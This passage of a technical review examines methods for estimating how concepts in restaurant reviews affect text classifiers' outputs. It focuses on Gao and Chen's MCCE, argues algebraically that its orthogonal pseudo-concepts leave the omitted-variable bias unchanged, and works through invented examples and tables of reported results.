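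On CEBaB, matching in the learned space had an average error of 0.52, compared with 0.58 for label matching and 0.59 for generic encoders. With ten matches, the errors were 0.46, 0.49 and 0.51. The gain was consistent across the five classifiers, but ChatGPT's rewrites had a much lower error.

The rewrites and wrong rewrites made little difference to these figures. Training without either set left the error at 0.52, and every other version of the objective that Gat and colleagues tried came within about 0.01 of that. They attribute this to the small number of candidates. When they added the human-edited counterfactuals to the candidates, matching in the learned space found them so reliably that the error fell to 0.09, lower than ChatGPT's. The full objective did help when they also added wrong rewrites to the candidates, giving an L2 error of 0.70, against 0.83 for an encoder trained without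 wrong rewrites.

So the main limit was the lack of suitable reviews. In their test on tweets written by GPT-4, Gat and colleagues deliberately made suitable texts even rarer by using only candidates about a different subject from the original. Matching in the learned space gave an error of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for generic encoders and 0.66 for both random and label matching.

### Isolated effects

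An analyst can also describe the rest of the text and adjust for it statistically, without looking for individual matches. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early example, TextCause, which uses BERT to adjust for the text when estimating effects such as how much a positive review increases a product's sales. Analysts often know the treated property only through a noisy substitute, such as a classifier's prediction, and TextCause was built to handle this problem. Pryzant and colleagues proved that the resulting bias is bounded if the analyst adjusts for the text.

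Lin and colleagues give a more general account. They divide a text into focal language, which expresses the attribute whose effect they want to estimate, and non-focal language, which is everything else. For example, in a study of how humour in film scripts affects audiences, humour is focal and the optimism that often accompanies it is non-focal. The isolated effect is the average difference that the focal attribute makes when the non-focal language has the same distribution with and without it.

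Since nobody can write down all the non-focal language, an analyst replaces it with a description z, such as counts of word categories or an encoding. The estimator combines two models. The outcome model g predicts the outcome from the focal attribute a (1 if present, 0 if absent) and z. The other model predicts from z alone how likely the text is to contain the attribute. The estimate is

average of [ g(1, z) − g(0, z) ] + average of [ γ × (Y − g(a, z)) ]

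where Y is the observed outcome. The weight γ is 1/P(a = 1 | z) for texts with the attribute and −1/P(a = 0 | z) for texts without it. The first average does what the S-Learner does. The second corrects it using the regression's errors, giving more weight to texts whose attribute is unusual for their description.

In the invented example, let a indicate whether the review praises the food, let z be the service label, and let g be a useless model that always predicts 0. The first average is then 0, so the whole estimate comes from the correction. Praise for the food has probability 3/4 when the service is good and 1/4 when it is bad, so the weights are 4/3 for the common combinations and 4 for the rare ones. The reviews that praise the food contribute 3/8 × 4/3 × 3 + 1/8 × 4 × 1 = 2, and those that criticise it contribute another 2. The total is 4, the correct effect. Statisticians call such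 estimators doubly robust because they are right on average if either of the two models is right.

This protects against a badly chosen model but not against a hidden concept, because both models use the same z. If z omits the service, every weight has an absolute value of 2 and the estimate is 5.

### Fidelity, overlap and the trade-off between them

Lin and colleagues measure two properties of the description z:

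- **Fidelity** is the average squared error of the outcome model, σ². A smaller value is better.
- **Overlap** is the average squared weight, ν². A smaller value is better here too. The minimum is 4, when texts with any given description are equally likely to have the attribute or lack it.

A more detailed description usually lowers σ² but raises ν², because it makes the focal attribute easier to guess. Using earlier work by econometricians, Lin and colleagues combine the two measures into a limit on the omitted-variable bias:

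|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

C_Y measures how much of the outcome model's remaining error the missing information would explain, and C_D measures how much that information would raise the overlap measure. With service hidden in the invented example, σ² is 0.75 and ν² is 4. Knowing the service would explain all the remaining error, so C_Y is 1. It would also raise ν² by a third, from 4 to 5.33, so C_D is the square root of a third, or 0.58. The limit is √(0.75 × 4) × 1 × 0.58 = 1, which equals the bias, 5 − 4. But this calculation needed the service labels, and an analyst without them has to guess C_Y and C_D.

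The robustness value avoids the guess. It is the estimate divided by σν, which is how large C_Y × C_D would have to be before the true effect could have the opposite sign. In the example it is 5/1.73 = 2.9, which is reassuring about the sign. The ranking of concepts can still be wrong, though. In the three-concept classifier from earlier, N = 2F + S + 2.2D, hiding service also gives food a robustness value of 2.9, but food wrongly ranks above decor.

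The main experiment used simulated votes on 5,000 Amazon reviews. In the plots that Lin and colleagues first published, raising the number of other categories in z from two to nine cut the squared error for the category "home" from roughly 5 to roughly 1, while the overlap measure stayed between about 6.2 and 6.8. The robustness value rose from about 0.7 to about 1.3. For internet slang, the overlap measure was worse, at about 14 to 20, but the extra categories still helped. For several attributes, however, going from two categories to about five did not improve the estimate, perhaps because the added categories gave little information about the votes.

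In one version of the experiment, which simulated the votes with a non-linear model, adding more categories to the description eventually made the results worse. For internet slang, the robustness value stayed about level up to six categories and then dropped sharply, and the estimate began to move away from the true effect. The overlap measure jumped with the ninth category because the other categories could by then predict the slang well. Lin and colleagues conclude that the best description for estimating that effect may contain only six categories.

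A second experiment used about 5,000 Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. The focal attribute was the drug the writer took, the outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their body weight, and the reference effect came from a clinical trial. Lin and colleagues tried descriptions ranging from word categories to encodings with hundreds of entries. Every confidence interval contained both the trial's result and zero, so the experiment does not show which description is best. The encoding from the sentence encoder MPNet had by far the worst overlap. Compressing the MPNet and RoBERTa encodings to 200 numbers improved their overlap with little loss of fidelity and moved both estimates inside the trial's own confidence interval.

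Compression keeps the directions in which the encodings vary most, so it could drop a concept that few texts mention, even if that concept strongly affects the outcome. This would appear in the measures only as a larger squared error, and only if the outcome model had been using the concept.

### From readers to classifiers

Lin and colleagues assume that all confounding lies in the text. For outcomes that depend on people, such as helpful votes and weight loss, this is reasonable when texts reach readers at random. It would fail if, for example, reviews that praise the food mostly reached readers who vote generously. A classifier's output depends only on the text, so the assumption holds by construction, which makes the problem easier in one respect.

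The fidelity measure is also easier to interpret because a classifier's output doesn't have the noise found in readers' votes. Readers disagree about the same review, so even a perfect description of it couldn't fully predict their votes.

Some limits carry over. The isolated effect is an average over texts, so it corresponds to the CaCE, not the ICaCE. An analyst can still compute g(1, z) − g(0, z) for a single review, but without the correction that makes the estimator doubly robust. The method estimates a direct effect because it holds everything else in the text fixed, including anything the treated concept causes. It also assumes that the focal labels are accurate, and Klein's experiments with mixed food and service scores give reason to doubt that.

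The overlap problem is the same for a classifier as for a reader, as long as the analyst uses only existing texts. It is less severe if the question is narrower. To estimate how the opinion of the food affects the scores of reviews that already praise it, an analyst needs similar reviews that criticise the food, but does not need a similar review that praises it for every one that criticises it. Lin and colleagues estimated this narrower average effect for the Reddit posts. An encoding of a whole review is still hard to hold fixed, because it includes the opinion of the food. Gao and Chen therefore remove from the encoding whatever a linear regression on the observed labels can predict, and use the rest as pseudo-concepts.

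## The Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer (MCCE)

MCCE regresses the classifier's output on the available concept labels and a few pseudo-concepts, which are numerical columns that the analyst computes from the texts to stand in for the missing labels. Gao and Chen presented the method in November 2024 as the first designed to estimate concept effects when some concepts are unobserved. MCCE needs the classifier's outputs on ordinary texts but no counterfactual texts.

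### What the method assumes

The omitted-variable formula already relied on Gao and Chen's assumption that the classifier's output is a weighted sum of the concepts. Under that assumption, if concept t changes from c to c′ and nothing else changes, then

N(x′) − N(x) = (c′ − c) β_t

where β_t is the same for every text. They justify this by citing earlier findings that concepts tend to have proportional influences on an outcome in different situations. The assumption rules out interactions. It also means that an explanation's error depends only on how far its coefficients are from the true ones, so the task becomes one of estimating the coefficients without bias.

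They also hypothesise that the encoding contains all the necessary information about every concept, including unobserved ones. This is plausible if the encoding comes from the classifier's own last layer, because the classifier computes its output from that encoding. However, a linear regression may not be able to separate a concept from the others even if the encoding contains it.

### Building the pseudo-concepts

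Let C_ob again be the table of observed labels, with one row per text, and let N be the classifier's outputs. The fitting procedure has four steps:

1. Run each training text through a language model and record its encoding. The encodings form a table H with one row per text.
2. Regress every column of H on the observed labels. The fitted values are PH, where P = C_ob(C_ob′C_ob)⁻¹C_ob′.
3. Keep the part that the labels fail to predict, C_pseud = (I − P)H. These columns are the pseudo-concepts. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged.)
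4. Fit a linear model with both sets of columns by choosing the coefficients that minimise the squared error:

N ≈ C_ob β̂_ob + C_pseud β̂_pseud

The pseudo-concepts are orthogonal to the labels, meaning that the products of any label column with any pseudo-concept column add up to zero over the training texts. The proof takes one line:

C_ob′C_pseud = (C_ob′ − C_ob′P)H = (C_ob′ − C_ob′)H = 0

The middle step works because C_ob′P = C_ob′C_ob(C_ob′C_ob)⁻¹C_ob′, and the first two factors cancel the third.

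Gao and Chen argue that orthogonality keeps the encoding from duplicating the labels, so that the pseudo-concepts add only information missing from the labels.

For the invented classifier N = 2F + S, suppose that service has no label and that the encoding is a single number that happens to equal S. Regressing S on F across the eight reviews used earlier gives a slope of 0.5, so the pseudo-concept is S − 0.5F. It equals 0.5 for the reviews that praise both food and service, −0.5 for those that criticise both, −1.5 for the review that praises only the food, and 1.5 for the one that praises only the service. Its absolute value is therefore largest for the two reviews that praise only one of them. A regression on F and the pseudo-concept reproduces all eight scores exactly, but this does not guarantee that the coefficient on food is right.

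The projection removes only what a linear regression can predict. In CEBaB, each concept has one column for each of its three labels, so the regression can capture any effect of a single concept on the encoding, but not effects that depend on a combination of concepts. If an entry in the encoding is high only when a review criticises both the food and the service, part of that entry remains in the pseudo-concepts even when both concepts have labels.

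### The statistical model behind the projection

Gao and Chen took the projection from work on factor models, a family of methods for data with many correlated columns. Fan, Lou and Yu (2022), in *Are Latent Factor Regression and Sparse Regression Adequate?*, start from a vector x of many observed variables and assume that a few hidden factors f drive all of them:

x = Bf + u

Here B gives the influence of each factor on each variable, and u is the part of x that is specific to individual variables. They then let the outcome depend on both parts:

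Y = f′γ + u′β + noise

Fan and colleagues call this the factor-augmented sparse linear regression model. Earlier methods usually kept only the factors or only the original variables. They test whether either simplification is adequate and apply their model to US macroeconomic series.

Both the factors f and the remainder u have to be estimated. Fan and colleagues estimate f by principal components, then estimate u by subtracting from the data their projection onto the estimated factors. MCCE applies the same operation, (I − P)H, with the observed labels in place of the estimated factors and the encodings in place of the observed variables.

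This substitution changes where the analyst looks for the hidden quantity. Fan and colleagues point out that their factors can represent unobserved confounders, which affect both the observed variables and the outcome. Their model recovers a confounder from what many variables have in common. In MCCE, labels the analyst already has take the place of the factors, so the hidden concept has to be found in the remainder. Fan and colleagues' proofs that the estimates approach the true values concern factors recovered from shared variation, and they require each factor to influence a large share of the variables, so they do not automatically apply to MCCE.

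### From the fitted model to an effect

To explain a new text x, the analyst switches the label of the treated concept, computes the linear model's prediction and subtracts the classifier's actual output:

MCCE(x, c → c′) = G(labels of x with C = c′, x) − N(x)

G, the fitted linear model, needs a pseudo-concept for the new text, but Gao and Chen's formula for it is hard to follow. It builds the projection from the new text's own label vector instead of using the regression fitted to the training texts. With nine label columns, that produces a nine-by-nine matrix, which cannot multiply an encoding of twelve numbers, although they report good results with twelve. The natural fix is to predict the new text's encoding from its labels, using the regression from step 2, and subtract the prediction from the actual encoding.

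Even then, it is unclear which label the prediction should use. Gao and Chen write that the text x stays unchanged when they switch the label, which suggests that the pseudo-concept stays the same. But the printed formula for G uses the labels in both places, so switching the label also changes the pseudo-concept. In the invented example, the review that praises only the food has a pseudo-concept of −1.5 with its original label and −0.5 with the switched one. The two readings can therefore give different effects for the same review.

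The formulas also include no step that reduces BERT's 768-number encoding to the dozen or so pseudo-concepts that gave the best results. Any such reduction could drop the hidden concept.

### The experiment on CEBaB

Gao and Chen fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3 to predict the star ratings of CEBaB reviews. They encoded each review as the last layer's vector for the special token that represents the whole text in BERT and RoBERTa, and for the final token in Llama 3. They withheld each of the four concepts in turn, then each of the six possible pairs, and measured the ICaCE-Error against the human-edited reviews in the test set.

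The comparison includes three other methods: label matching (Approx), the S-Learner, and a causal proxy model (CPM) trained on human edits. The table gives the average errors, where lower is better.

| Classifier | Distance | Concepts withheld | Approx | S-Learner | CPM | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | L2 | one | 1.52 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| BERT | L2 | two | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
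| BERT | Cosine | one | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| BERT | Cosine | two | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | L2 | one | 1.48 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | L2 | two | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| RoBERTa | Cosine | one | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | Cosine | two | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 | L2 | one | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | L2 | two | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
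| Llama 3 | Cosine | one | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 | Cosine | two | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

MCCE had a lower error than the S-Learner in every row, and also on the norm difference. Its error rose less when a second concept was unobserved. For BERT, the S-Learner's L2 error rose from 1.10 to 1.29, while MCCE's rose from 0.99 to 1.02. Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts effectively reduce the bias from unobserved concepts.

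They describe MCCE as on par with the CPM or better. MCCE did better in nine of the 18 comparisons, counting those on the norm difference, and the CPM did better in eight, with one tie. Most of the gaps are small. MCCE's lead exceeds the standard deviations of both methods in five cases, four of them on the cosine distance, and the CPM's lead never does. These standard deviations measure how much the error varies with the choice of withheld concepts, not how much it would vary if the models were retrained.

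MCCE, using only factual texts, did about as well as the CPM, which is still a respectable result because human edits are expensive to collect.

### Problems with the comparison

For the S-Learner in this experiment, Gao and Chen subtract the classifier's actual output, as they do for MCCE. The usual S-Learner, found in the work of Abraham and colleagues and in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, subtracts the regression's own prediction instead. Gao and Chen's version therefore counts the difference between the output and the prediction as part of the concept's effect, and hidden concepts increase that difference.

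In the invented example with service hidden, the regression is 2.5F, and the usual S-Learner estimates an effect of 5 for every review that criticises the food. The true effect is 4, so the error is always 1. The altered version subtracts each review's actual score from 2.5, giving 5.5 for the three reviews that also criticise the service, which score −3, and 3.5 for the one that praises it, which scores −1. Its average error is 1.25. A model that fitted the scores exactly would avoid the extra 0.25, even if its coefficient for food were just as wrong. At least part of MCCE's advantage over the S-Learner could therefore come from a closer fit rather than from less biased coefficients.

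Gao and Chen call the S-Learner a special case of MCCE without the pseudo-concepts. But their S-Learner is a logistic regression and MCCE is a linear regression, so the two differ in the type of regression as well as in the pseudo-concepts. MCCE's linear model without the pseudo-concept columns would be a more informative baseline.

The results for label matching are also odd. Hiding a label should leave Approx with fewer concepts to match on and so raise its error, at least slightly. But its average errors with one and two concepts withheld are identical to two decimals in eight of the nine combinations of classifier and distance. Perhaps Gao and Chen matched on all four labels throughout.

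The exception is the cosine distance for Llama 3, where Approx, the S-Learner and the CPM all did worse with one concept withheld than with two. Approx's error, for example, was 0.72 with one withheld and 0.64 with two. In that row, all three baselines have the same averages and standard deviations as they do for RoBERTa, which suggests a copying error. If so, MCCE's lead over the CPM there (0.51 to 0.57) is unreliable. That lead is one of the five that exceed the standard deviations.

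The errors are not on the same scale as those in earlier studies, which compared lists of probabilities. The error of a matching estimate is the distance between the classifier's outputs for the match and for the edited review. Two lists of probabilities can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, but Gao and Chen report an average error of 1.52 for BERT. Their outputs therefore can't be probabilities, and are probably the raw scores to which the linearity assumption applies.

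The experiment has no result with all four concepts labelled, which would show how much of each method's error comes from the missing labels. The older studies cannot supply one. The CPM paper reported a cosine distance of 0.35 for BERT with human edits and all four concepts, while Gao and Chen reported 0.56 with one concept withheld. The missing label can hardly explain this increase, because a CPM trained on edited pairs relies on the editor, not on labels, to keep the other concepts the same. Some other difference in the set-up probably caused most of it.

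Gao and Chen attribute the CPM's disadvantage to its need for labelled counterfactual data. However, the CPM paper also trained proxies on sampled pairs of factual reviews, the same kind of data MCCE uses. Hidden confounders should harm that version, so it would have been the closest competitor, but Gao and Chen did not include it. They also left out rewrites by a language model, which had done much better than label matching on CEBaB a year earlier.

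### The coefficients as a global explanation

Because MCCE is linear, its coefficients for the labels describe the classifier's behaviour over all texts. Gao and Chen report these coefficients for BERT with the food concept withheld and the one-star coefficients set to zero. The table lists the coefficients for the five-star score beside the effects, in stars, that Abraham and colleagues measured on their own BERT classifier.

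| Concept | Negative | Unknown | Positive | Positive minus negative | Measured effect, negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | −1.60 | −0.29 | 0.99 | 2.59 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | −1.25 | −0.11 | 1.06 | 2.31 | 1.27 |
| Noise | −0.85 | −0.27 | 0.93 | 1.78 | 0.75 |

Only differences within a concept have a clear meaning. Every review has exactly one of the three labels for each concept, so one could add 1 to all three service coefficients and subtract 1 from all three noise coefficients without changing any prediction. (For the same reason, the inverse in the formula for P does not exist when all nine columns are present. An analyst has to drop redundant columns or use a generalised inverse.)

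The differences rank the three concepts in the same order as the measured effects, even though MCCE had no labels for food, the concept with the largest effect. The ratio of ambiance to service is also 0.89 in both. Noise appears relatively more important, at 0.69 of the effect of service instead of 0.53. The two studies used different classifiers and units, so this is only a rough check.

In MCCE, praise for the service has a coefficient of 1.20 for the four-star score and 0.99 for the five-star score, so it raises the former slightly more. Gao and Chen say the CPM cannot give global explanations like these. It has no coefficients to inspect, but averaging its estimates over many reviews would give a global effect for each concept and rating. The S-Learner also has coefficients.

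### MCCE as a classifier

Gao and Chen also trained MCCE to predict the star ratings themselves instead of the classifier's output. The macro-F1 scores were as follows.

| Encodings from | Original classifier | MCCE, one concept withheld | MCCE, two withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

They take the small drop in scores when a second concept is withheld as further evidence that the pseudo-concepts capture what the labels miss. The scores show that the labels and pseudo-concepts together contain most of what is needed to predict a rating. But an encoding from a model fine-tuned on the ratings should predict them well with any number of labels, and an explainer can predict ratings well even if it misattributes effects between food and service.

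A CPM can also replace the classifier. In the CPM paper, the version that marks a change with an extra token, trained on pairs of factual reviews, matched the original classifier's macro-F1 score for all four types of classifier tested (0.70 for BERT). MCCE has the advantage that users can see how much each labelled concept contributes. They cannot interpret the contributions of the pseudo-concepts in the same way, because nobody has defined what the pseudo-concepts mean.

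### Choosing the number of pseudo-concepts

The analyst has to choose the number of pseudo-concepts in advance. Gao and Chen found that it should be about equal to the number of observed label columns or slightly larger. When they withheld one concept, the other three gave nine columns, and nine or twelve pseudo-concepts worked best. They have no theoretical explanation for this and leave that to later work.

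Surprisingly, the rule for the number of pseudo-concepts depends on what has labels rather than on what is missing. With two concepts withheld there are only six label columns, so the rule gives fewer pseudo-concepts even though more of the text is unexplained. Fan and colleagues also have to choose a number of factors, but statisticians have several ways to estimate it from the data, and Fan and colleagues' results hold with any estimate that converges to the true number.

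The choice is also harder for MCCE's intended users. Finding the number with the lowest ICaCE-Error requires counterfactual texts, which MCCE does not otherwise need. An analyst with only factual texts could instead choose the number that gives the best predictions of the classifier's output on new texts, but that number is not guaranteed to give the most accurate effects.

### Further tests

Gao and Chen acknowledge that they tested MCCE on a single data set with only four labelled concepts. They say that MCCE could handle many more concepts with modifications based on Fan and colleagues' work, and that it should also apply to data other than text, but they tested neither claim. They say they ran no further tests because they knew of no other public data set with the labelled counterfactuals needed to measure concept effects.

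LIBERTy has since supplied three more, but Toker and colleagues did not include MCCE among the eight methods they compared. Their order score would suit a test of MCCE because it avoids the problem of scale. Concepts that cause one another would complicate the test, because LIBERTy's reference effects are total effects, whereas a regression with labels for every concept estimates direct effects. To test MCCE on the problem it was designed for, one could withhold a concept that shares a cause with the treated concept but neither causes it nor results from it.

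## Whether orthogonal pseudo-concepts remove the bias

Gao and Chen built the pseudo-concepts to carry only information that the labels lack. The projection that ensures this also stops the pseudo-concepts from changing the labels' coefficients. The published formulas imply that, under least squares, MCCE gives every label the same coefficient as a plain linear regression on the labels alone. That coefficient still contains the whole omitted-variable bias, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the pseudo-concepts reduce it.

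### What orthogonality does to the coefficients

MCCE chooses its coefficients to minimise the squared error

‖N − C_ob β_ob − C_pseud β_pseud‖²

Expanding the square gives only one term that contains both sets of coefficients, 2β_ob′C_ob′C_pseud β_pseud. The projection makes C_ob′C_pseud zero, so this term vanishes and the squared error separates:

‖N − C_ob β_ob‖² + ‖N − C_pseud β_pseud‖² − ‖N‖²

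Only the first part contains β_ob, and it is the squared error of a regression with no pseudo-concepts at all. Its minimum is at

β̂_ob = (C_ob′C_ob)⁻¹C_ob′N

This is the estimate from which the bias formula started, so the bias is the same with or without the pseudo-concepts.

If two sets of columns in a linear regression are orthogonal, the coefficients of one set are the same whether or not the regression includes the other. Statisticians have known this for about a century, and Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents it as a corollary of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. The result is algebraic and needs no assumption about how the data arose.

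In the invented example, N = 2F + S with service unlabelled, the encoding equals S and the pseudo-concept is S − 0.5F. The fitted model is

2.5F + 1 × (S − 0.5F)

This equals 2F + S, so it reproduces every score, but food's coefficient is still 2.5, as it was without the pseudo-concept, and the estimated effect is 5 instead of 4. Adding S without the projection would have given food its correct coefficient of 2. The projection raises it back to 2.5 because it attributes to food everything that food and service share.

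A larger language model, more pseudo-concepts or a compressed version of them would not change the label coefficients, because any weighted sum of columns orthogonal to the labels is also orthogonal to them. A penalty on large coefficients does not help either if it treats the label and pseudo-concept coefficients separately. Gao and Chen found that nine or twelve pseudo-concepts worked best, but the number can only have affected how well the model fitted the outputs. Pseudo-concepts also leave in the small errors from chance correlations in the sample, which labels for the hidden concept would remove.

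### Residualising the wrong variable

Residualising a variable means replacing it with the part that another variable fails to predict. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, regressing N on the part of food that service fails to predict, F − 0.5S, gives food's coefficient with service held fixed. That part is 0.5 or −0.5 for the six reviews in which the opinions agree, and 1.5 or −1.5 for the two in which they differ. The regression gives 12/6 = 2, the correct answer. Ding's other textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), stresses that residualising the variable of interest is crucial, while residualising the outcome is optional. MCCE instead residualises the stand-in for service and leaves food unchanged.

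The factor model that inspired MCCE has the opposite arrangement. Fan and colleagues remove the hidden factors f from the observed variables x, which is the right direction for estimating the effects of x when f confounds them. Their paper also writes the model in a second form:

Y = f′φ + x′β + noise, where φ = γ − B′β

Here γ is the factors' coefficient when the regression includes the remainder u, and φ is what the factors contribute beyond x. MCCE uses the labels as f and reports γ, but the effect of food with service held fixed depends on φ. In the example, B is 0.5, β is 1 and φ is 2, so γ is 2.5.

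### The same mistake in psychology and spatial statistics

Psychologists have made a version of this mistake, usually because they wanted to avoid correlated predictors. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, reanalysed an experiment in which ten people read seven sentences. When the number of new arguments in a sentence (roughly, the new things it mentions) was the only predictor, each one added 1.512 seconds to the reading time. But sentences with more new arguments also have more words. When the regression included the word count, the effect of new arguments was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When it included only the part of the word count that new arguments did not predict, the effect was 1.512 seconds again, and Wurm and Fisicaro remark that such an analysis "controls for nothing."

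The standard error also became misleadingly small, falling from 0.477 with new arguments alone to 0.424 with the original word count and 0.305 with the residualised one. Confidence intervals for MCCE's coefficients would also be misleadingly narrow. In the invented example the fit is perfect, so the interval would contain only the wrong value, 2.5.

Spatial statisticians have faced this problem when mapping disease. A regression of cancer rates on pollution, for example, can omit something else that varies by region, so analysts add a spatial effect, a flexible term that absorbs regional patterns. Adding it can change pollution's coefficient. Pim, Prates and Carvalho (2026), in *Spatial Confounding*, show that in one widely used model the coefficient with the spatial effect equals the coefficient without it minus (X′X)⁻¹X′γ̂, where X contains the observed variables and γ̂ is the estimated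 spatial effect. In 2006 Reich, Hodges and Zadnik proposed forcing the spatial effect to be orthogonal to X, which makes the subtracted term zero. MCCE uses the same projection, but they proposed it to keep the coefficients from changing.

Khan and Calder (2019), in *Restricted Spatial Regression Methods*, proved that for linear models, every method of this type gives the same average estimates as a regression that ignores location. The intervals around those estimates were often narrower than those from the simpler regression, so they recommend leaving the spatial effect out. They also showed that choosing better spatial patterns cannot solve the problem. In MCCE, this would correspond to using a better encoder.

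The projection is harmless if the hidden variables don't overlap with the observed ones. *Evaluating recent methods to overcome spatial confounding* (2022) notes that the restricted models implicitly assume this and that the assumption may not be very realistic. For text classifiers, the assumption would mean that the hidden concepts are uncorrelated with the labelled ones, in which case a linear regression on the labels is already unbiased.

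### Why the measured error can fall anyway

MCCE can have a lower ICaCE-Error than the S-Learner even if the two have identical coefficients, because Gao and Chen subtract the classifier's actual output from the model's prediction after the switch. If G(x) is the fitted model's prediction for the original text and β_t is the true coefficient of the treated concept, then

estimate − true effect = (c′ − c)(β̂_t − β_t) + [G(x) − N(x)]

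The first term is the bias in the coefficient and the second is the fit error. Gao and Chen argue that an explanation's error depends only on its coefficients, but this leaves out the fit error. Useful pseudo-concepts reduce the fit error, so the model's measured error falls even though the bias stays the same.

The fit error cancels in the S-Learner as Abraham and colleagues define it. The table applies the three formulas to the reviews in the invented example that criticise the food. All three use the same linear coefficient for food, 2.5, and MCCE keeps its pseudo-concept fixed.

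| Review | True effect | S-Learner, minus actual output | MCCE | S-Learner, minus its own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises food and service (three reviews) | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Criticises food, praises service (one review) | 4 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average error | – | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |

MCCE does better than the S-Learner that subtracts the actual output, but it gains nothing against the usual version.

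The average squared error is exactly the squared bias plus the average squared fit error, because least-squares residuals average zero among the training texts that share a label. In the example, the total is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 without the pseudo-concept and 1 + 0 = 1 with it. Better pseudo-concepts can remove the fit error but not the bias.

Measured error can also fall when there was no bias to remove. Suppose that only decor is hidden in the three-concept classifier N = 2F + S + 2.2D. Decor is independent of the other two concepts, so the regression gives food its correct coefficient of 2. Subtracting the actual output still produces an error of 2.2 for every review, because the regression omits decor. A pseudo-concept that captures decor removes the whole error without changing food's coefficient.

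This may explain why the S-Learner's error rose much more than MCCE's when Gao and Chen withheld a second concept. With fewer labels, a regression fits the outputs less well, but an encoding from the classifier's own last layer can make up for the lost labels. Their scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the difference this explains, because their S-Learner was also a logistic regression. But MCCE's small increase in error is not evidence that its coefficients stayed accurate.

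### Recomputing the pseudo-concept after the switch

So far the pseudo-concept has kept its original value. If the analyst instead recomputes it from the new label and the unchanged encoding, as the formula for G also allows, the prediction changes for two reasons, and the estimated effect becomes

(c′ − c)(β̂_t − Γ_t β̂_pseud)

where Γ_t is how much the encoding changes, on average, with the treated label when the other labels stay the same. In the example, with the encoding equal to S, this gives food a coefficient of 2.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, so the effect is the correct 4. The expression in the second bracket is φ from the factor model. It is also the coefficient the label would have in a regression on the labels and the original encoding, so recomputing undoes the projection.

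The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how much of the treated concept the encoding contains. The true effect of food is 4, and the table gives the estimated effect for four encodings, each a single number.

| What the encoding records | Pseudo-concept | Effect if the pseudo-concept stays fixed | Effect if the analyst recomputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S − 0.5F | 5 | 4 |
| F + S | S − 0.5F | 5 | 2 |
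| 2F + S | S − 0.5F | 5 | 0 |
| S − 0.5F | S − 0.5F | 5 | 5 |

The second row is wrong because the encoding absorbs part of food's effect. A review that criticises both food and service has an encoding of −2, and the encoding would change if the review praised the food instead. If the food label becomes +1 but the encoding stays at −2, the prediction corresponds to S = −3, which is worse service than any review describes. The predicted score therefore rises only from −3 to −1.

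All four encodings produce the same pseudo-concept, and therefore the same fit, so an analyst cannot use predictive accuracy to find out which row applies. The result can also change when an encoding arranges the same information differently. With the entries F and S, the pseudo-concept built from F is zero for every review, and recomputing returns 4 if the fitting routine gives that column no weight. With the entries F and F + S, recomputing returns 2.

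MCCE's encodings are closest to the third row. Gao and Chen take them from the classifier's last layer, and many networks compute their output as a weighted sum of that layer's entries. In such networks, holding the encoding fixed also fixes the output, so the label's estimated effect is zero, just as it would be if an analyst held the whole text constant. Estimates near zero would have a cosine distance of about 1 from the reference effects, but MCCE's distances were between 0.50 and 0.57. This suggests that Gao and Chen kept the pseudo-concepts fixed, although heavy compression of the encodings could also explain these distances.

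Taken literally, the printed formula matches neither interpretation. Its dimensions agree when there are as many pseudo-concepts as label columns, but even then it does not produce a useful pseudo-concept. With one label and a one-number encoding, the projection P is F²/F² = 1, so I − P is 0 and every new review gets a pseudo-concept of zero. The prediction reduces to 2.5F, and the measured error is again 1.25.

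The inverse in the formula for P does not exist, but this is harmless by comparison, because dropping two of the nine label columns leaves seven independent ones without changing any prediction.

### Mini-batches and non-linear losses

The algebra assumes least squares on the whole data set, but neural networks are usually trained on small batches of texts. Recomputing the projection for each batch makes the labels and pseudo-concepts orthogonal within every batch. The gradient for the label coefficients then does not depend on the pseudo-concepts, so with the same batches and starting values the coefficients follow the same path as they would without pseudo-concepts, even if training also changes the encoder. If the projection is computed only once, over the whole data set, the pseudo-concepts change the gradient in individual batches, but these changes cancel over a full pass. Stopping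 early could leave a small discrepancy, but there is no reason to expect it to move the estimates towards the true coefficients.

*A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) describes another problem that batches cause in models that add a linear part to a neural network and use the same projection. When a batch has fewer texts than the linear part has columns, the projected part is zero. Predictions also depend on which texts are in the same batch.

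With a non-linear loss, such as the one in logistic regression, orthogonal columns can change the label coefficients. Gao and Chen may have used such a loss for some results, since they set the coefficients for one star to zero, as is conventional in logistic regression with several classes. Suppose the log-odds of a high rating are 2F + S. A logistic regression on food alone gives it a coefficient of 2.17. Adding the pseudo-concept lets the model reproduce the log-odds exactly, as 2.5F + (S − 0.5F), so food's coefficient rises from 2.17 to 2.5, further from the true value of 2.

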